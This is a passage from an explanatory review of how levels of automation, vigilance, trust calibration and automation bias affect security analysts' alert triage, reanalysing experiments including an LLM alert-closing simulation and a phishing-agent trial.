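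*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* is also cited for the view that intermediate levels suit tasks of this type, but its results are mixed. Performance was significantly worse when people and the system generated options together than when either did so alone. Automating the choice between options reduced workload but improved performance only slightly.

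The group using decision support, an intermediate level of automation, rated its trust in the tool at 3.6 out of 5, while the other levels averaged 2.8. The paper's remark that participants tend to prefer intermediate levels seems to rest on this score, because the paper reports no question about preference, unlike the later survey of 720 analysts. Although the decision support group trusted the tool most, it had the lowest hit rate of all five levels when the threat rate was 5%.

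### Adding up the points

Since participants were told what each answer was worth, the fairest test is to count their points. For a block with T threats and N harmless alerts, a hit rate H and a false alarm rate F give an average score of

score = 10T × (2H − 1) + N × (1 − 2F)

Ten screens contain 200 alerts. With 5% threats, T is 10 and N is 190. The action with approval group therefore scored about 100 × 0.02 + 190 × 0.935, or 180 points. The next table gives the score for every level and for two strategies that require no effort.

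| Level or strategy | Points with 5% threats | Points with 20% threats |
|---|---|---|
| Manual control | 173 | 151 |
| Decision support | 172 | 257 |
| Action with approval | 180 | 277 |
| Action with veto | 154 | 200 |
| Full automation | 181 | 345 |
| Marking every alert harmless | 90 | −240 |
| Marking every alert a threat | −90 | 240 |
| Perfect answers | 290 | 560 |

When 20% of alerts were threats, full automation scored 68 points higher, equivalent to catching three or four more threats per block. Manual control and action with veto did worse than marking every alert as a threat without reading it.

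With 5% threats, full automation and action with approval are effectively tied. The gap between them is 2 points, and catching one more threat in a block is worth 20. The researchers had also set the tool to catch 80% of threats, but it happened to catch 85%. At exactly 80% hits and 20% false alarms, full automation would have scored 174 and come second. The paper gives only averages, with no significance tests or measure of how much individuals varied, so even the larger gap with 20% threats could partly reflect who happened to be in each group.

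The ranking changes again if the groups are compared by sensitivity (d′) instead of points. Decision support comes first with 5% threats, manual control comes first with 20%, and full automation is fourth in both cases. People were fairly good at telling the two kinds of alert apart, but much too reluctant to call anything a threat. With 20% threats, the manual group could in theory have scored about 440 points, far more than the tool, if it had kept the same sensitivity but flagged alerts as readily as the points justified.

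That theoretical score assumes that participants missed threats out of caution, and I doubt they did.

 

Participants in the manual group had four and a half seconds per alert to check four columns against a list of 20 codes. Anyone who reached an alert and checked it properly would get it right, which explains why this group flagged so few harmless ones. They probably missed threats mainly in rows they never got to and marked harmless by default. Telling them to flag more alerts would only make them guess.

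### Good advice that people overrode

Cassenti and colleagues found that participants at all three intermediate levels of automation tended to override the tool's recommendation to mark an alert as a threat, even though a miss was penalized ten times as heavily as a false alarm.

Rejecting an unchecked warning was a mistake under these rules. With penalties of F = 1 and D = 10, the threshold rule F ÷ (F + D) gives 1/11, so participants should mark an alert as a threat if the chance that it is one exceeds about 9%. The tool's warnings were well above that threshold: 18% were correct when 5% of alerts were threats, and about half were correct when 20% of alerts were threats. Of the alerts the tool marked harmless, only 1% and 6% were threats in those two conditions. Both rates are below the threshold, so participants could have left those alerts alone.

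The action with approval group could have scored higher by accepting everything the tool marked harmless and spending the 90 seconds checking only its warnings. There were about five or six warnings per screen, which leaves at least 14 seconds for each. Someone who checked them all correctly would have kept the tool's hit rate and removed its false alarms, scoring about 260 points with 5% threats and 408 with 20%, compared with 181 and 345 for full automation. Partial automation could therefore have been the best level in this experiment if participants had used it this way.

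People also make poor use of good advice in other fields. In *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis on aids for telling signals from noise, the aids improved people's judgements, but people used them very inefficiently. It made little difference whether the advice was presented as a confidence rating, a likelihood or a verbal description. If that holds for security alerts, a SOC may get more from decision support by changing which alerts analysts check than by changing how the tool words its advice.

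Professional analysts also tend to disagree with tools in this direction. In a working SOC described in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), analysts and an AI assistant reached opposite verdicts on seven tickets. In all seven, the assistant's draft verdict was "malicious" and the analyst decided "benign". The assistant was clearly wrong on only one. The other six could have gone either way, so the analysts weren't obviously wrong to overrule it.

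### How costly a miss has to be

The ten-to-one scoring was the researchers' choice, and a SOC would have its own view of what a missed attack costs. A short calculation finds the point at which full automation becomes the better choice. Let p be the share of alerts that are attacks, and let one missed attack cost as much as k false alarms. The average cost per alert is then

cost = p × (1 − H) × k + (1 − p) × F

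Full automation has a higher hit rate than the partial level, which saves p × k × (difference in hit rate). It also has a higher false alarm rate, which costs (1 − p) × (difference in false alarm rate). The saving exceeds the cost when

k > ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (difference in false alarm rate ÷ difference in hit rate)

At 5% threats, full automation is better than action with approval if a miss is worse than about 9.7 false alarms (19 × (0.174 ÷ 0.34)). The experiment treated a miss as 10 times as bad as a false alarm, only just above that threshold, which is why the two levels tied.

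| Full automation compared with | Break-even with 5% threats | Break-even with 20% threats |
|---|---|---|
| Manual control | 9.0 | 2.4 |
| Decision support | 8.9 | 3.3 |
| Action with approval | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Action with veto | 5.2 | 1.7 |

Real attacks are usually much rarer than 5% of alerts, and the break-even point rises quickly as they get rarer. At one attack per 1,000 alerts, with the same hit and false alarm rates, full automation would beat action with approval only if a miss did more harm than about 510 false alarms. If an analyst takes 20 minutes to dismiss a false alarm, 510 of them take 170 hours. A serious intrusion could easily do more harm than losing that much time, so full automation might still be the better choice.

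But the formula assumes that somebody has time to check every false alarm. In a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, the tool would raise about 2,070 false alarms, enough to occupy 86 analysts for eight hours each. At the false alarm rate of the action with approval group, there would be about 330, enough for 14 analysts. A team of 20 could check all 330 but not all 2,070, so with the tool it would miss attacks that the tool had correctly flagged.

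People's hit rates probably wouldn't stay the same either. Cassenti and colleagues cite research in which people became less vigilant once real signals fell below 1%. That would lower the break-even point, because boredom doesn't affect the tool.

A better tool would change the comparison far more. Suppose it caught 95% of threats and flagged only 5% of harmless alerts. If 5% of alerts were threats, full automation would do better than manual control as long as a miss was more than about 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm, down from 9.0 times. Full automation's advantage over the partial levels is harder to predict, since people who received better advice would presumably do better too.

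### What "approval" and "veto" meant in practice

Action with veto did badly because overriding a single recommendation removed all the others from the screen, which a veto doesn't have to do. The participant then had to sort all 20 alerts by hand. The tool made about four mistakes per screen, and only about one screen in 87 would have had none, so participants had to choose between accepting several mistakes and sorting the whole screen themselves in what was left of the 90 seconds.

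The group did worse than this dilemma alone would explain. If people had left some screens to the tool and done the rest as well as the manual group, a false alarm rate of 12.8% would have come with a hit rate of about 68%, but their hit rate was 56%. Perhaps they lost time before deciding to override, although with so few participants the gap could also be due to chance. In a real SOC, cancelling the isolation of one computer doesn't cancel every other action the tool has planned, so the low score isn't an argument against action with veto. Cassenti and colleagues list fine-tuning this level among their next steps.

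In the "action with approval" condition, leaving a recommendation unclicked counted as approving it. This was closer to a veto over each alert, and the condition's fairly good scores may reflect that arrangement more than approval itself. The experiment cannot show what happens when an analyst is away from her desk and can't veto a recommendation.

### Newer experiments and simulations

Much of the newer research varies something other than the level of automation. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) compared people whose alarms were 50% false with people whose alarms were 86% false. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) compared four ways of explaining an AI tool's advice. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) says few experiments have tested how a tool's confidence signals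 affect analysts' decisions, particularly where one kind of error is more harmful than the other.

Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, used a model with no human participants to study a SOC in which analysts review some alerts and the tool acts alone on the rest. They assumed that analysts confirm 90% of the real attacks they review and wrongly confirm 5% of the false alarms. When analysts reviewed 12% of alerts, the system stopped 97.1% of attacks and acted on 12.6% of harmless events. When they reviewed everything, those figures fell to 88.5% and 0.7%, because the modelled analysts dismissed nearly all the false alarms but also one in ten real attacks.

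In the model by Aljumaily and colleagues, total cost is lowest when analysts review either as few alerts as possible or all of them, although the paper concludes that an amount in between is best. Detection and false alarms both fall in a straight line as analysts review more alerts, so total cost also follows a straight line and is lowest at one end. If 2% of events are attacks, as the paper assumes, the break-even point is where a missed attack costs as much as 49 × (0.119 ÷ 0.086), or about 68, false alarms. Above that, total cost is lowest with as little review as possible, and otherwise with full review. A middle amount could be best if analysts looked at the most doubtful alerts first, but in the model they pick alerts at random.

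The direction of the result also depends on this model's assumption that an alert nobody reviews leads to a successful response, which means human review can only cause attacks to be missed. If a tool can close alerts, however, automation can cause missed attacks too. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, built a simulation based on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure and used language models to decide which alerts should reach analysts. A language model acting without restrictions removed 90% of the false positives it received, but also removed between 31% and 44% of the attacks.

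Canale then used a fixed policy to send the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and let the model close other alerts only when it was at least 90% confident. With these limits, Gemini 4 closed alerts for none of the 25 attacks left to it in three simulated runs, and for four attacks in three further runs. This is decent evidence for limiting which alerts a tool may close, rather than choosing one level of automation for all of them.

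Canale's simulation, however, counts an attack as found once it reaches an analyst. In Cassenti and colleagues' experiment, no group of people caught more than 67% of the threats they were shown. Professionals with more time should do better than those hurried online workers, but if they also caught only 67%, a SOC that sent them every attack would still miss a third of the attacks, about as many as the unrestricted model removed.

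## What happens when highly automated monitoring fails?

When a tool handles nearly all of a SOC's alerts correctly, analysts get through more work with less effort. They also get less practice and know less about what is happening on the network, so they may be less able to take over when the tool fails. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Nearly all the evidence for it comes from simulated process control and aviation, and researchers still disagree about whether it applies to experienced professionals.

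### Losing touch with the network

Suppose a hospital's security tool has closed harmless alerts and isolated infected computers on its own for a year, and then a faulty update stops it from raising alerts. Analysts rarely opened routine cases during that year, so nobody on shift has looked recently at the server's normal traffic. In 1983, Bainbridge called this an irony of automation: the more a system can do, the less prepared its operators are to step in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents.

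Handling fewer cases weakens analysts' situation awareness, their ability to know what is happening, understand it and anticipate what comes next. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate association between awareness and task performance. This doesn't prove that losing awareness causes mistakes, since skilled people probably have more awareness anyway. Analysts also need to know what their own tool has done, or they may mistake its actions for an attack, as happened in the Defender incident of spring 2025.

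When highly automated monitoring fails, diagnosis takes longer because the analyst first has to realise that an empty queue means a broken tool and not a quiet night. One of Emge's administrators, working under full automation, didn't notice that the software had failed. People may also misjudge how ready they are to take over. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a Macquarie University study in which people using driving automation recognised hazards more slowly than active drivers but overestimated their awareness and readiness. Analysts may be similarly overconfident when a manager asks whether they could take over.

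Recovery is also slower, because the analyst has to isolate machines by hand, using commands she hasn't typed for a year, while the intruder keeps moving through the network. She may also have fewer colleagues to help if the SOC cut its night shift because the tool was working well.

### Eighteen experiments

The main evidence for the lumberjack effect is Onnasch and colleagues' 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. They came from fields such as aviation and process control, and none concerned network security. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later defended the meta-analysis against critics in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

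Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis used rankings. For each experiment, it ranked the conditions from least to most automated, ranked their results, and measured how well the two orders agreed with a statistic called Kendall's tau. Without ties, this is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Three levels of automation make three pairs. If performance improves with automation in all three, τ is 3/3, or 1; if it falls in one, τ is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. A negative value means the outcome tends to fall as automation increases.

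| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | 16 | +0.51 |
| Main task, after people take over from failed automation | 9 | −0.34 |
| Second task, automation working | 8 | +0.29 |
| Second task, after people take over | 3 | 0 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance but worse performance after a takeover. The fall in workload narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), and the fall in awareness was barely significant (p = 0.049). Tau measures how consistent a pattern is, not how large, so a SOC can't use the value of −0.34 to estimate how many more minutes a takeover would need.

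The meta-analysis also proposed a boundary between automation that only analyses information and automation that chooses actions, beyond which harm seemed most likely. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average τ was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for takeovers.

The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of those six experiments measured a takeover and the same three researchers ran both. One was the 2012 experiment by Manzey and colleagues, which entered the calculation as −0.82 even though they called the takeover effect weak. This can happen because the calculation uses ranks, so a small but significant loss counts as much as a large one.

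### Taking over a simulated life-support system

Manzey and colleagues trained their 56 engineering students for a day and then gave them five 40-minute blocks of work, each with six faults. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks. In the middle three, one group continued by hand while each of the other groups used one of the three aids.

When the aids worked correctly, students using them diagnosed practically every fault correctly, compared with 91% in the manual group. All three aids gave the same diagnoses, but students whose aid also made the repairs sent the correct repair order after 21 seconds on average, compared with 28 seconds for the other two aids. These students seem to have accepted the diagnosis more readily, and on the hardest faults they skipped some of the checks.

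When the aids were removed in the last block, no group had become significantly worse at diagnosis. Students who had controlled the oxygen level by hand during faults improved with practice at keeping it within range, while those whose aid had done this for them got slightly worse. Of the three measures, the effect was significant on only this one, and only when the researchers combined the two less automated groups.

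So the students fell behind in the skill they had stopped using but kept the one they still practised. By analogy, an analyst who investigates alerts but lets the tool isolate every computer might forget how to do the isolation, but an occasional drill could fix that. Leaving the investigation to the tool seems riskier, because judgement about unfamiliar attacks is harder to restore quickly. The experiment lasted two days, so it can't show the effect of a year without practice.

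The result also fits the proposed boundary poorly. The aid that recommended repairs was already choosing actions, yet its users improved as much as those who received only a diagnosis. The loss appeared with the aid that carried out repairs after the student confirmed them, so an intermediate level of automation, action with approval, didn't protect the students' skills.

After 18 correct diagnoses, the automated aid gave a false one. It misled 6 of the 14 students who received only diagnoses, 7 of the 14 who also received recommendations, and 5 of the 14 whose aid made the repairs. The differences between these groups were not significant. In the manual group, 13 of 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly. The researchers had explicitly warned the students to check the aid, and 11 of the 18 who followed the false diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong.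 This form of automation bias is a problem for any SOC that relies on analyst approval, because its records would show that the analyst had looked at the evidence.

### Students and professionals

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Only one of those four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured how well participants took over from the automation, and the degree of automation made no difference.

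The two critics, Jamieson and Skraaning, then tested licensed nuclear power plant crews in a full-scale simulator, and reported the results in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). As automation increased, the crews' situation awareness rose and they handled failures no worse.

Wickens and colleagues concede that the meta-analysis lacked real operators, but they don't accept the nuclear experiment as a proper test. A valve in the plant failed, while the automated system that guided the crew through its procedures kept working. The awareness questionnaire asked which readings were important, not what they were at the time. Each condition had only eight crews, too few to rule out a moderate effect. The operators also reported more trouble staying involved at higher levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020)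 and kept their sceptical conclusion.

For a SOC, the most important point is that the valve stuck while the guidance system was working. This is like an attack that arrives while the security tool is working, and more automation could well help there. But the valve failure is weak evidence about what happens when the tool wrongly closes the alert for a real attack.

A newer and much larger experiment supports the lumberjack effect, although it also used students. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students directed simulated air traffic. For half of them, the automation highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether they would come too close. For the other half, it resolved the conflicts itself. The automation missed the same six of 30 conflicts in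 both groups, and the students with highlighting resolved those six faster than the other group did.

The students had still been judging pairs of aircraft themselves, which probably kept them aware of the traffic. But failures at a rate of one in five are frequent enough for anyone to expect, unlike the first failure of a tool that has worked for months. Griffiths and colleagues also found that people resolved fewer missed conflicts when their workload or fatigue was above their own average. This is a problem for a SOC whose tool breaks down, because the whole queue then falls to the analysts at once.

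The drop in performance when people take over from failed automation is therefore fairly well established for novices in simple simulations, but its size among professionals is unknown. A tier 1 analyst a few months into the job may be more like the students than the nuclear crews.

### Watching for rare attacks

Even an analyst with good skills and awareness may struggle if her only job is to watch. In *Cyber Vigilance*, Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016) asked 24 volunteers from a US Air Force base and the surrounding area to watch lists of network addresses for 40 minutes. If the newest address and port number matched an earlier entry, this represented an attack, and they had three seconds to press a key. New entries appeared 8 or 16 times a minute, and 5% or 20% of them were attacks.

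| Condition | Attacks caught, first 10 minutes | Last 10 minutes | Whole session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% attacks, slow | 87.5% | 75.0% | 88.5% |
| 5% attacks, fast | 60.4% | 43.8% | 55.7% |
| 20% attacks, slow | 95.8% | 80.2% | 89.1% |
| 20% attacks, fast | 77.1% | 77.6% | 77.2% |

Across all four conditions, detection stayed at about 80% for half an hour and then dropped to 69%. People caught fewer attacks when attacks were rare, but only at the fast pace, and this pattern was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

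Each condition had only six people. In the slow condition with few attacks, each person saw four attacks every ten minutes, so the fall from 87.5% to 75% amounts to three more misses among 24 attacks. Sawyer and colleagues recommend 30-minute shifts, but one experiment of this size is weak evidence for that. They also acknowledge that software could have done the matching, and that real attacks probably make up well under 5% of events.

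In *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense*, Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023) criticise other vigilance tasks for fitting on one screen and requiring no security skills. Their own task uses three monitors and asks people to recognise and rank threats. Performance improved over time when the task was at maximum difficulty throughout. It declined when the difficulty rose from minimum to maximum, but rising difficulty would lower performance even without fatigue. Attention evidently doesn't always fade after half an hour, and practice can outweigh fatigue.

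The effects of pace and rarity are by themselves a reason not to have people only watch a tool. They must catch the tool's mistakes, which become rarer as the tool improves. These effects are also a reason not to have people read every alert, because the alerts come quickly and attacks are rare among them.

A filter can increase both the share of alerts that are attacks and the time analysts have for each alert. The tool in the first worked example flagged 478 of 2,000 alerts and caught 85 of 100 attacks. If analysts read all 2,000 alerts at the fast pace, 5% would be attacks, and at a detection rate of 56% they would catch 56. If they read only the 478 flagged alerts, 18% would be attacks and they would have time to work at the slow pace. At a detection rate of 89%, they would catch about 76, even though the tool had already missed 15. These detection rates come from an address-matching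 task and won't transfer exactly to alert triage, but the gap is wide enough that filtering could help despite the filter's mistakes.

### A missed attack and a wrongly isolated server

A tool can close an alert about a real attack as harmless, or isolate a healthy server. People are much more likely to notice the second error, because ward staff will complain within minutes if the hospital server goes offline. A wrongly closed alert prompts no complaints, and Sawyer and colleagues point out that a successful attack may leave no trace.

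| Level of automation | Real attack closed as harmless | Healthy server wrongly isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | The analyst can catch it if she checks alerts labelled harmless | The analyst can catch it before she isolates the server |
| Action with approval | The analyst can catch it if she checks before approving the closure | The analyst can catch it before the server goes offline |
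| Action with veto | The alert closes unless she objects in time | The server goes offline unless she objects in time |
| Full automation | Only a later audit or visible damage reveals it | Users report it after the server goes offline |

Requiring an analyst's approval suits the isolation of important servers, because a SOC does this rarely enough that each request can get proper attention, and the analyst can ask the server's owner whether the activity is expected. But approval alone is weak protection, since 18 of the 42 students in Manzey's study accepted a wrong diagnosis. The analyst might do better to write down her own explanation of the activity before she sees the tool's. If the server is taken offline by mistake, someone on shift must know how to reconnect it without the tool.

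Requiring an analyst to approve each closure works badly. The tool in the worked example closes 1,522 alerts, of which 15 are real attacks. An analyst approving every closure would find that only about 1% were attacks, a much lower rate than in the hardest condition of the vigilance experiment. She would also have to read three quarters of the alerts, which is work the tool was meant to spare her.

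Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people who work in SOCs and had used large language models. As they delegated more to these models, their concern shifted from false alarms to attacks missed through over-reliance. The researchers had put over-reliance on a list of risks for interviewees to discuss, so we can't tell from the interviews how readily practitioners think of it unprompted. The researchers also didn't count missed attacks.

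As a remedy, Sawyer and colleagues suggest planting artificial attacks among the alerts that people review so that attacks are less rare, but they warn that this also leads people to raise more false alarms. An attacker who floods the SOC with harmless alerts makes attacks rarer. To raise the share of attacks among the 1,522 closed alerts from 1% to 5%, a SOC would have to plant about 64. Reaching 20% would take about 362, which is hardly practical.

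Planting even a few dozen attacks would give the SOC a measure of how often reviewers miss them, which it otherwise lacks. If reviewers find only 32 of 64 planted attacks, they are probably missing about half of the real ones too, provided the planted ones are equally hard to spot.

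## How do analysts come to trust or distrust an automated tool?

Checking every verdict would use up the time an automated tool saves, so analysts need to know when to rely on it. Experiments suggest that people judge this partly from unreliable clues, such as a confident tone. Explanations often make people more willing to accept a tool's advice without helping them notice when the advice is wrong.

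### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it leads analysts to rely on a tool as much as its accuracy in the case at hand warrants. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because a tool may handle one kind of alert well and another badly.

In this invented example, a tool gives verdicts on 100 alerts from laptops and 100 from servers. It gets 95 of the laptop alerts right but only 60 of the server alerts. An analyst working without it would get 80 of each right.

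| What the analyst does | Laptops correct | Servers correct | Total out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses her own judgement throughout | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Follows the tool on laptops only | 95 | 80 | 175 |
| Follows the tool throughout | 95 | 60 | 155 |

An analyst who starts to follow the tool on laptops gets 15 more alerts right. If a good month then leads her to follow it on servers too, she gets 20 more wrong and does worse overall than she would with no tool.

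Researchers can measure calibration by asking people for a decision before and after they see the tool's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes two such measures. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person changed her mind, out of those where she was wrong at first and the tool was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which she kept her decision, out of those where she was right at first and the tool was wrong. Someone who always accepts the advice scores perfectly on the first measure and zero on the second.

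Questionnaires can't replace these measures. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people with higher trust scores followed an AI system's advice more often, but the scores accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often people followed it. People who say they trust a level of automation, as participants did with decision support in Cassenti and colleagues' experiment, therefore don't necessarily use it well.

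### Early mistakes and confident wording

Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, observed how participants' reliance on an AI tool changed during a simulated triage session. Participants worked through a stream of alerts, some clearly harmless, some clearly malicious, and others borderline or misleading. The tool recommended a priority and severity for each alert, with a short explanation. Software recorded every decision, and participants occasionally explained their reasoning.

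Some participants gradually came to accept nearly everything the tool recommended. They decided faster as the session went on and described their later decisions as "obvious". Others saw a misleading recommendation early and kept checking by hand and overriding the tool, even after it had improved. A serious failure was more likely than a gradual improvement to change people's habits.

Some lasting doubt after an early error is reasonable. Suppose an analyst thinks a new tool is equally likely to be good (right 95% of the time) or poor (right 70% of the time). If its first recommendation is wrong, the odds that it is good fall from even to 1:6 (0.05:0.30). Each correct recommendation then multiplies those odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.36. She needs six in a row to get back to even odds, and 16 to be 95% sure that the tool is good. It is therefore sensible for her to stay suspicious for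 a dozen alerts, but not for several hundred. In a real SOC, she may never find out which recommendations were correct.

Participants also accepted assertive recommendations more often than hedged ones, even if they had been sceptical before. A run of high-confidence recommendations sped up the drift into acceptance, while varied confidence seemed to slow it. Sceptical participants took cautious phrasing as confirmation of their doubts, so hedging, though honest, can make it harder for a vendor to regain their trust.

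These findings are best treated as plausible hypotheses. The method and results sections give no number of participants and no statistical tests, so readers can't tell how common each pattern was or whether chance could explain it. Not all the participants were professional analysts, although Malamas and Koutras selected people familiar with technical systems and alerts. Professionals have seen many tools fail, which might make them either quicker or slower to trust a tool again after an early error.

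Another problem with the comparison involving early errors is that all participants should have met the same ones, since they saw the same alerts in the same order and the tool behaved the same way for everyone. The comparison may therefore be between people who noticed an early error and people who didn't. People already inclined to check would notice more errors and also override the tool more often later, even if the early error had no effect on them. An experiment could settle this by randomly choosing half the participants to see an early error.

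If first impressions last, a SOC should introduce a tool carefully. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, two researchers working in the SOC used the AI assistant for their own triage until they were comfortable closing tickets with it. They offered it to experienced analysts only after that, and the analysts could choose whether to use it.

### Reliability and checking

Complacency means checking an automated tool too little. Cain (2016), in *Trust and Complacency in Cyber Security*, measured it by counting how often people clicked on log entries to see their details. The 101 participants, first-year psychology students, searched the entries for attacks with the help of alerts from a simulated intrusion detection system. Attacks made up 13% of the entries. The detector missed 2.75% of the attacks for one group and 40% for the other, and Cain told each group how reliable its detector was.

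Students with the reliable detector made about 188 clicks on average, and the others about 397. Cain had expected students to trust the reliable detector more and therefore check less. But the recorded trust scores were lower for the reliable detector (14.3 against 18.8), and including them in the analysis hardly weakened the link between reliability and checking.

Cain suggests that students with the poor detector spent longer on the task and so had more time to form trust, or that novices didn't understand which part of the system the questions were about. A scoring mistake could also explain the result. The questionnaire has twelve items rated from 1 to 7, so the total must be at least 12, yet the recorded scores run from 5 to 35. That is the range for five answers, and five of the items are about distrust, such as whether the system is deceptive. If the scores are the total of those five,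 the students trusted the better detector more, as Cain had predicted. Even then, trust didn't explain the difference in checking. The students may have used the reliability figure Cain gave them instead.

The students with the better detector may not have checked too little. They would have had to open about 240 unflagged entries to find one missed attack, compared with about 18 for the other group (these estimates ignore false alarms). They halved their clicks, which is a modest reduction given that difference. Cain's measure counts any reduction in checking as complacency, even one that calibrated trust would produce.

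### False alarms

Earlier experiments found that people who know how often an alarm is right tend to follow it about that often. This is a poor strategy if they have no other evidence and both kinds of error are equally bad. Someone who follows a 75% reliable alarm three quarters of the time, at random, is right 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), while someone who always follows it is right 75% of the time.

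In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden gave people evidence to check but didn't tell them how reliable the alarms were. They recruited volunteers through a university's computing courses, mailing lists and security office, and analysed the results of 51. Each alarm concerned a user who had logged in from two cities within a short time, such as Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart. Participants decided whether to escalate it to a senior analyst, using a guide that listed typical travel times and innocent explanations. One group saw 25 real and 25 false alarms, while the other saw 7 real and 43 false, a false alarm rate of 86%.

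| Result | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of real alarms escalated (sensitivity) | 83% | 86% |
| Median share of escalations that were real (precision) | 80% | 33% |
| Median time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
| Average share of all decisions that were correct | 75% | 76% |

The differences in precision and time were statistically significant, but the difference in sensitivity was not (p = 0.098). Layman and Roden conclude that a detector with only 50% false alarms would make analysts substantially more accurate.

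However, precision fell mostly because the second group had far more false alarms to judge. On average, the first group escalated 78% of real alarms and, as its precision implies, about 20% of false ones. Someone who applied the same rates to 7 real and 43 false alarms would escalate about 5.5 real and 8.4 false ones, a precision of 39%. The second group's average precision was 42%, so its members seem to have judged each alarm about as well as the first group did.

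People in the second group took 21 seconds per alarm, compared with 16 in the first. They may have checked more carefully because the alarms seemed unreliable, or they may have had too few real examples to learn from. False alarms may also just take longer to assess, since people have to rule out explanations such as a private network that disguises the user's location. The experiment doesn't show that false alarms made anyone distrust the detector, because it didn't measure trust and both groups were equally confident in their decisions.

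### Automation bias in SOCs

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that automation bias produces. An analyst makes an error of commission by isolating a healthy server because the tool recommended it, and an error of omission by overlooking an attack because the tool didn't flag it.

Tilbury and Flowerday (2024) reviewed 48 articles on SOC automation in *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*. To reduce automation bias and complacency, they recommend that a tool show its past accuracy and its confidence in each recommendation, give reasons for its advice, and list the options it rejected. In *The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers* (2024), they advise SOCs to plan automation around specific tasks and processes, evaluate the tools' performance, and train analysts to use them. In *Humans and Automation*, they recommend higher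 levels of automation for well-defined processes and less severe threats, with analysts handling anything ambiguous.

The advice is sensible, but it comes from a reading of the literature, not from a test of whether the measures reduce bias. Tilbury and Flowerday also link bias and complacency to analysts' reports of missing or ignoring critical alerts. But analysts with too many alerts would miss some even if they trusted no tool.

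A trial at Microsoft tested two of these remedies together. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, recruited 167 professional security analysts to judge emails that employees had reported as suspicious. One group saw the verdicts and reasoning of Microsoft's AI agent, and Bono told them truthfully that 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. A control group had no AI help. The agent had made no mistakes on the real emails, so Bono created some by reversing some of its verdicts and attaching plausible justifications.

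| Email and verdict | Correct with the agent | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, and the agent agrees | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, and the agent agrees | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, but the agent calls it malicious | 46% | 52% |
| Malicious, but the agent calls it harmless | 54% | 83% |

Only the differences in the second and fourth rows were statistically significant. When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, the share of analysts who missed it rose from 17% to 46%, even though they knew how reliable the agent was and could inspect the email themselves.

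Bono awarded four points for correctly classifying a malicious email and one for a harmless email, so calling an email malicious earned more points on average only if the chance that it was malicious exceeded 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. Among the emails the agent cleared, the chance was 5%, so analysts who accepted those verdicts without looking were following the incentives and weren't necessarily careless.

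Whether a SOC should show analysts these verdicts depends on how much harm a missed attack would do. The next table applies the trial's rates to 1,000 cleared emails, 50 of them malicious.

| How the SOC handles 1,000 cleared emails | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts review them without seeing the verdict | 9 | 333 |
| Analysts review them and see the verdict | 23 | 133 |
| The agent closes them with no review | 50 | 0 |

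Closing the emails without review is best if a missed attack is less than about 5 times as harmful as a false alarm, showing the verdict is best between about 5 and 14 times, and hiding the verdict is best above that. Bono recommends closing them without review because analysts mostly agree with the agent, and this recommendation fits his four-to-one scoring. But a phishing email that gives an intruder a working password could easily do more harm than 14 false alarms. A SOC that audits closed cases to find such mistakes should probably hide the tool's verdict from the auditor.

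The more accurate the agent, the stronger the case for trusting it. If 1% of cleared emails were malicious, hiding the verdict would be better than showing it only if a missed attack were more than about 72 times as bad as a false alarm. The trial may also overstate the effect of the verdict itself, because the agent sorted the queue for the analysts who saw its verdicts. They saw the wrongly cleared email among 19 harmless ones, while the control group saw the emails in random order. Each analyst saw only one such email.

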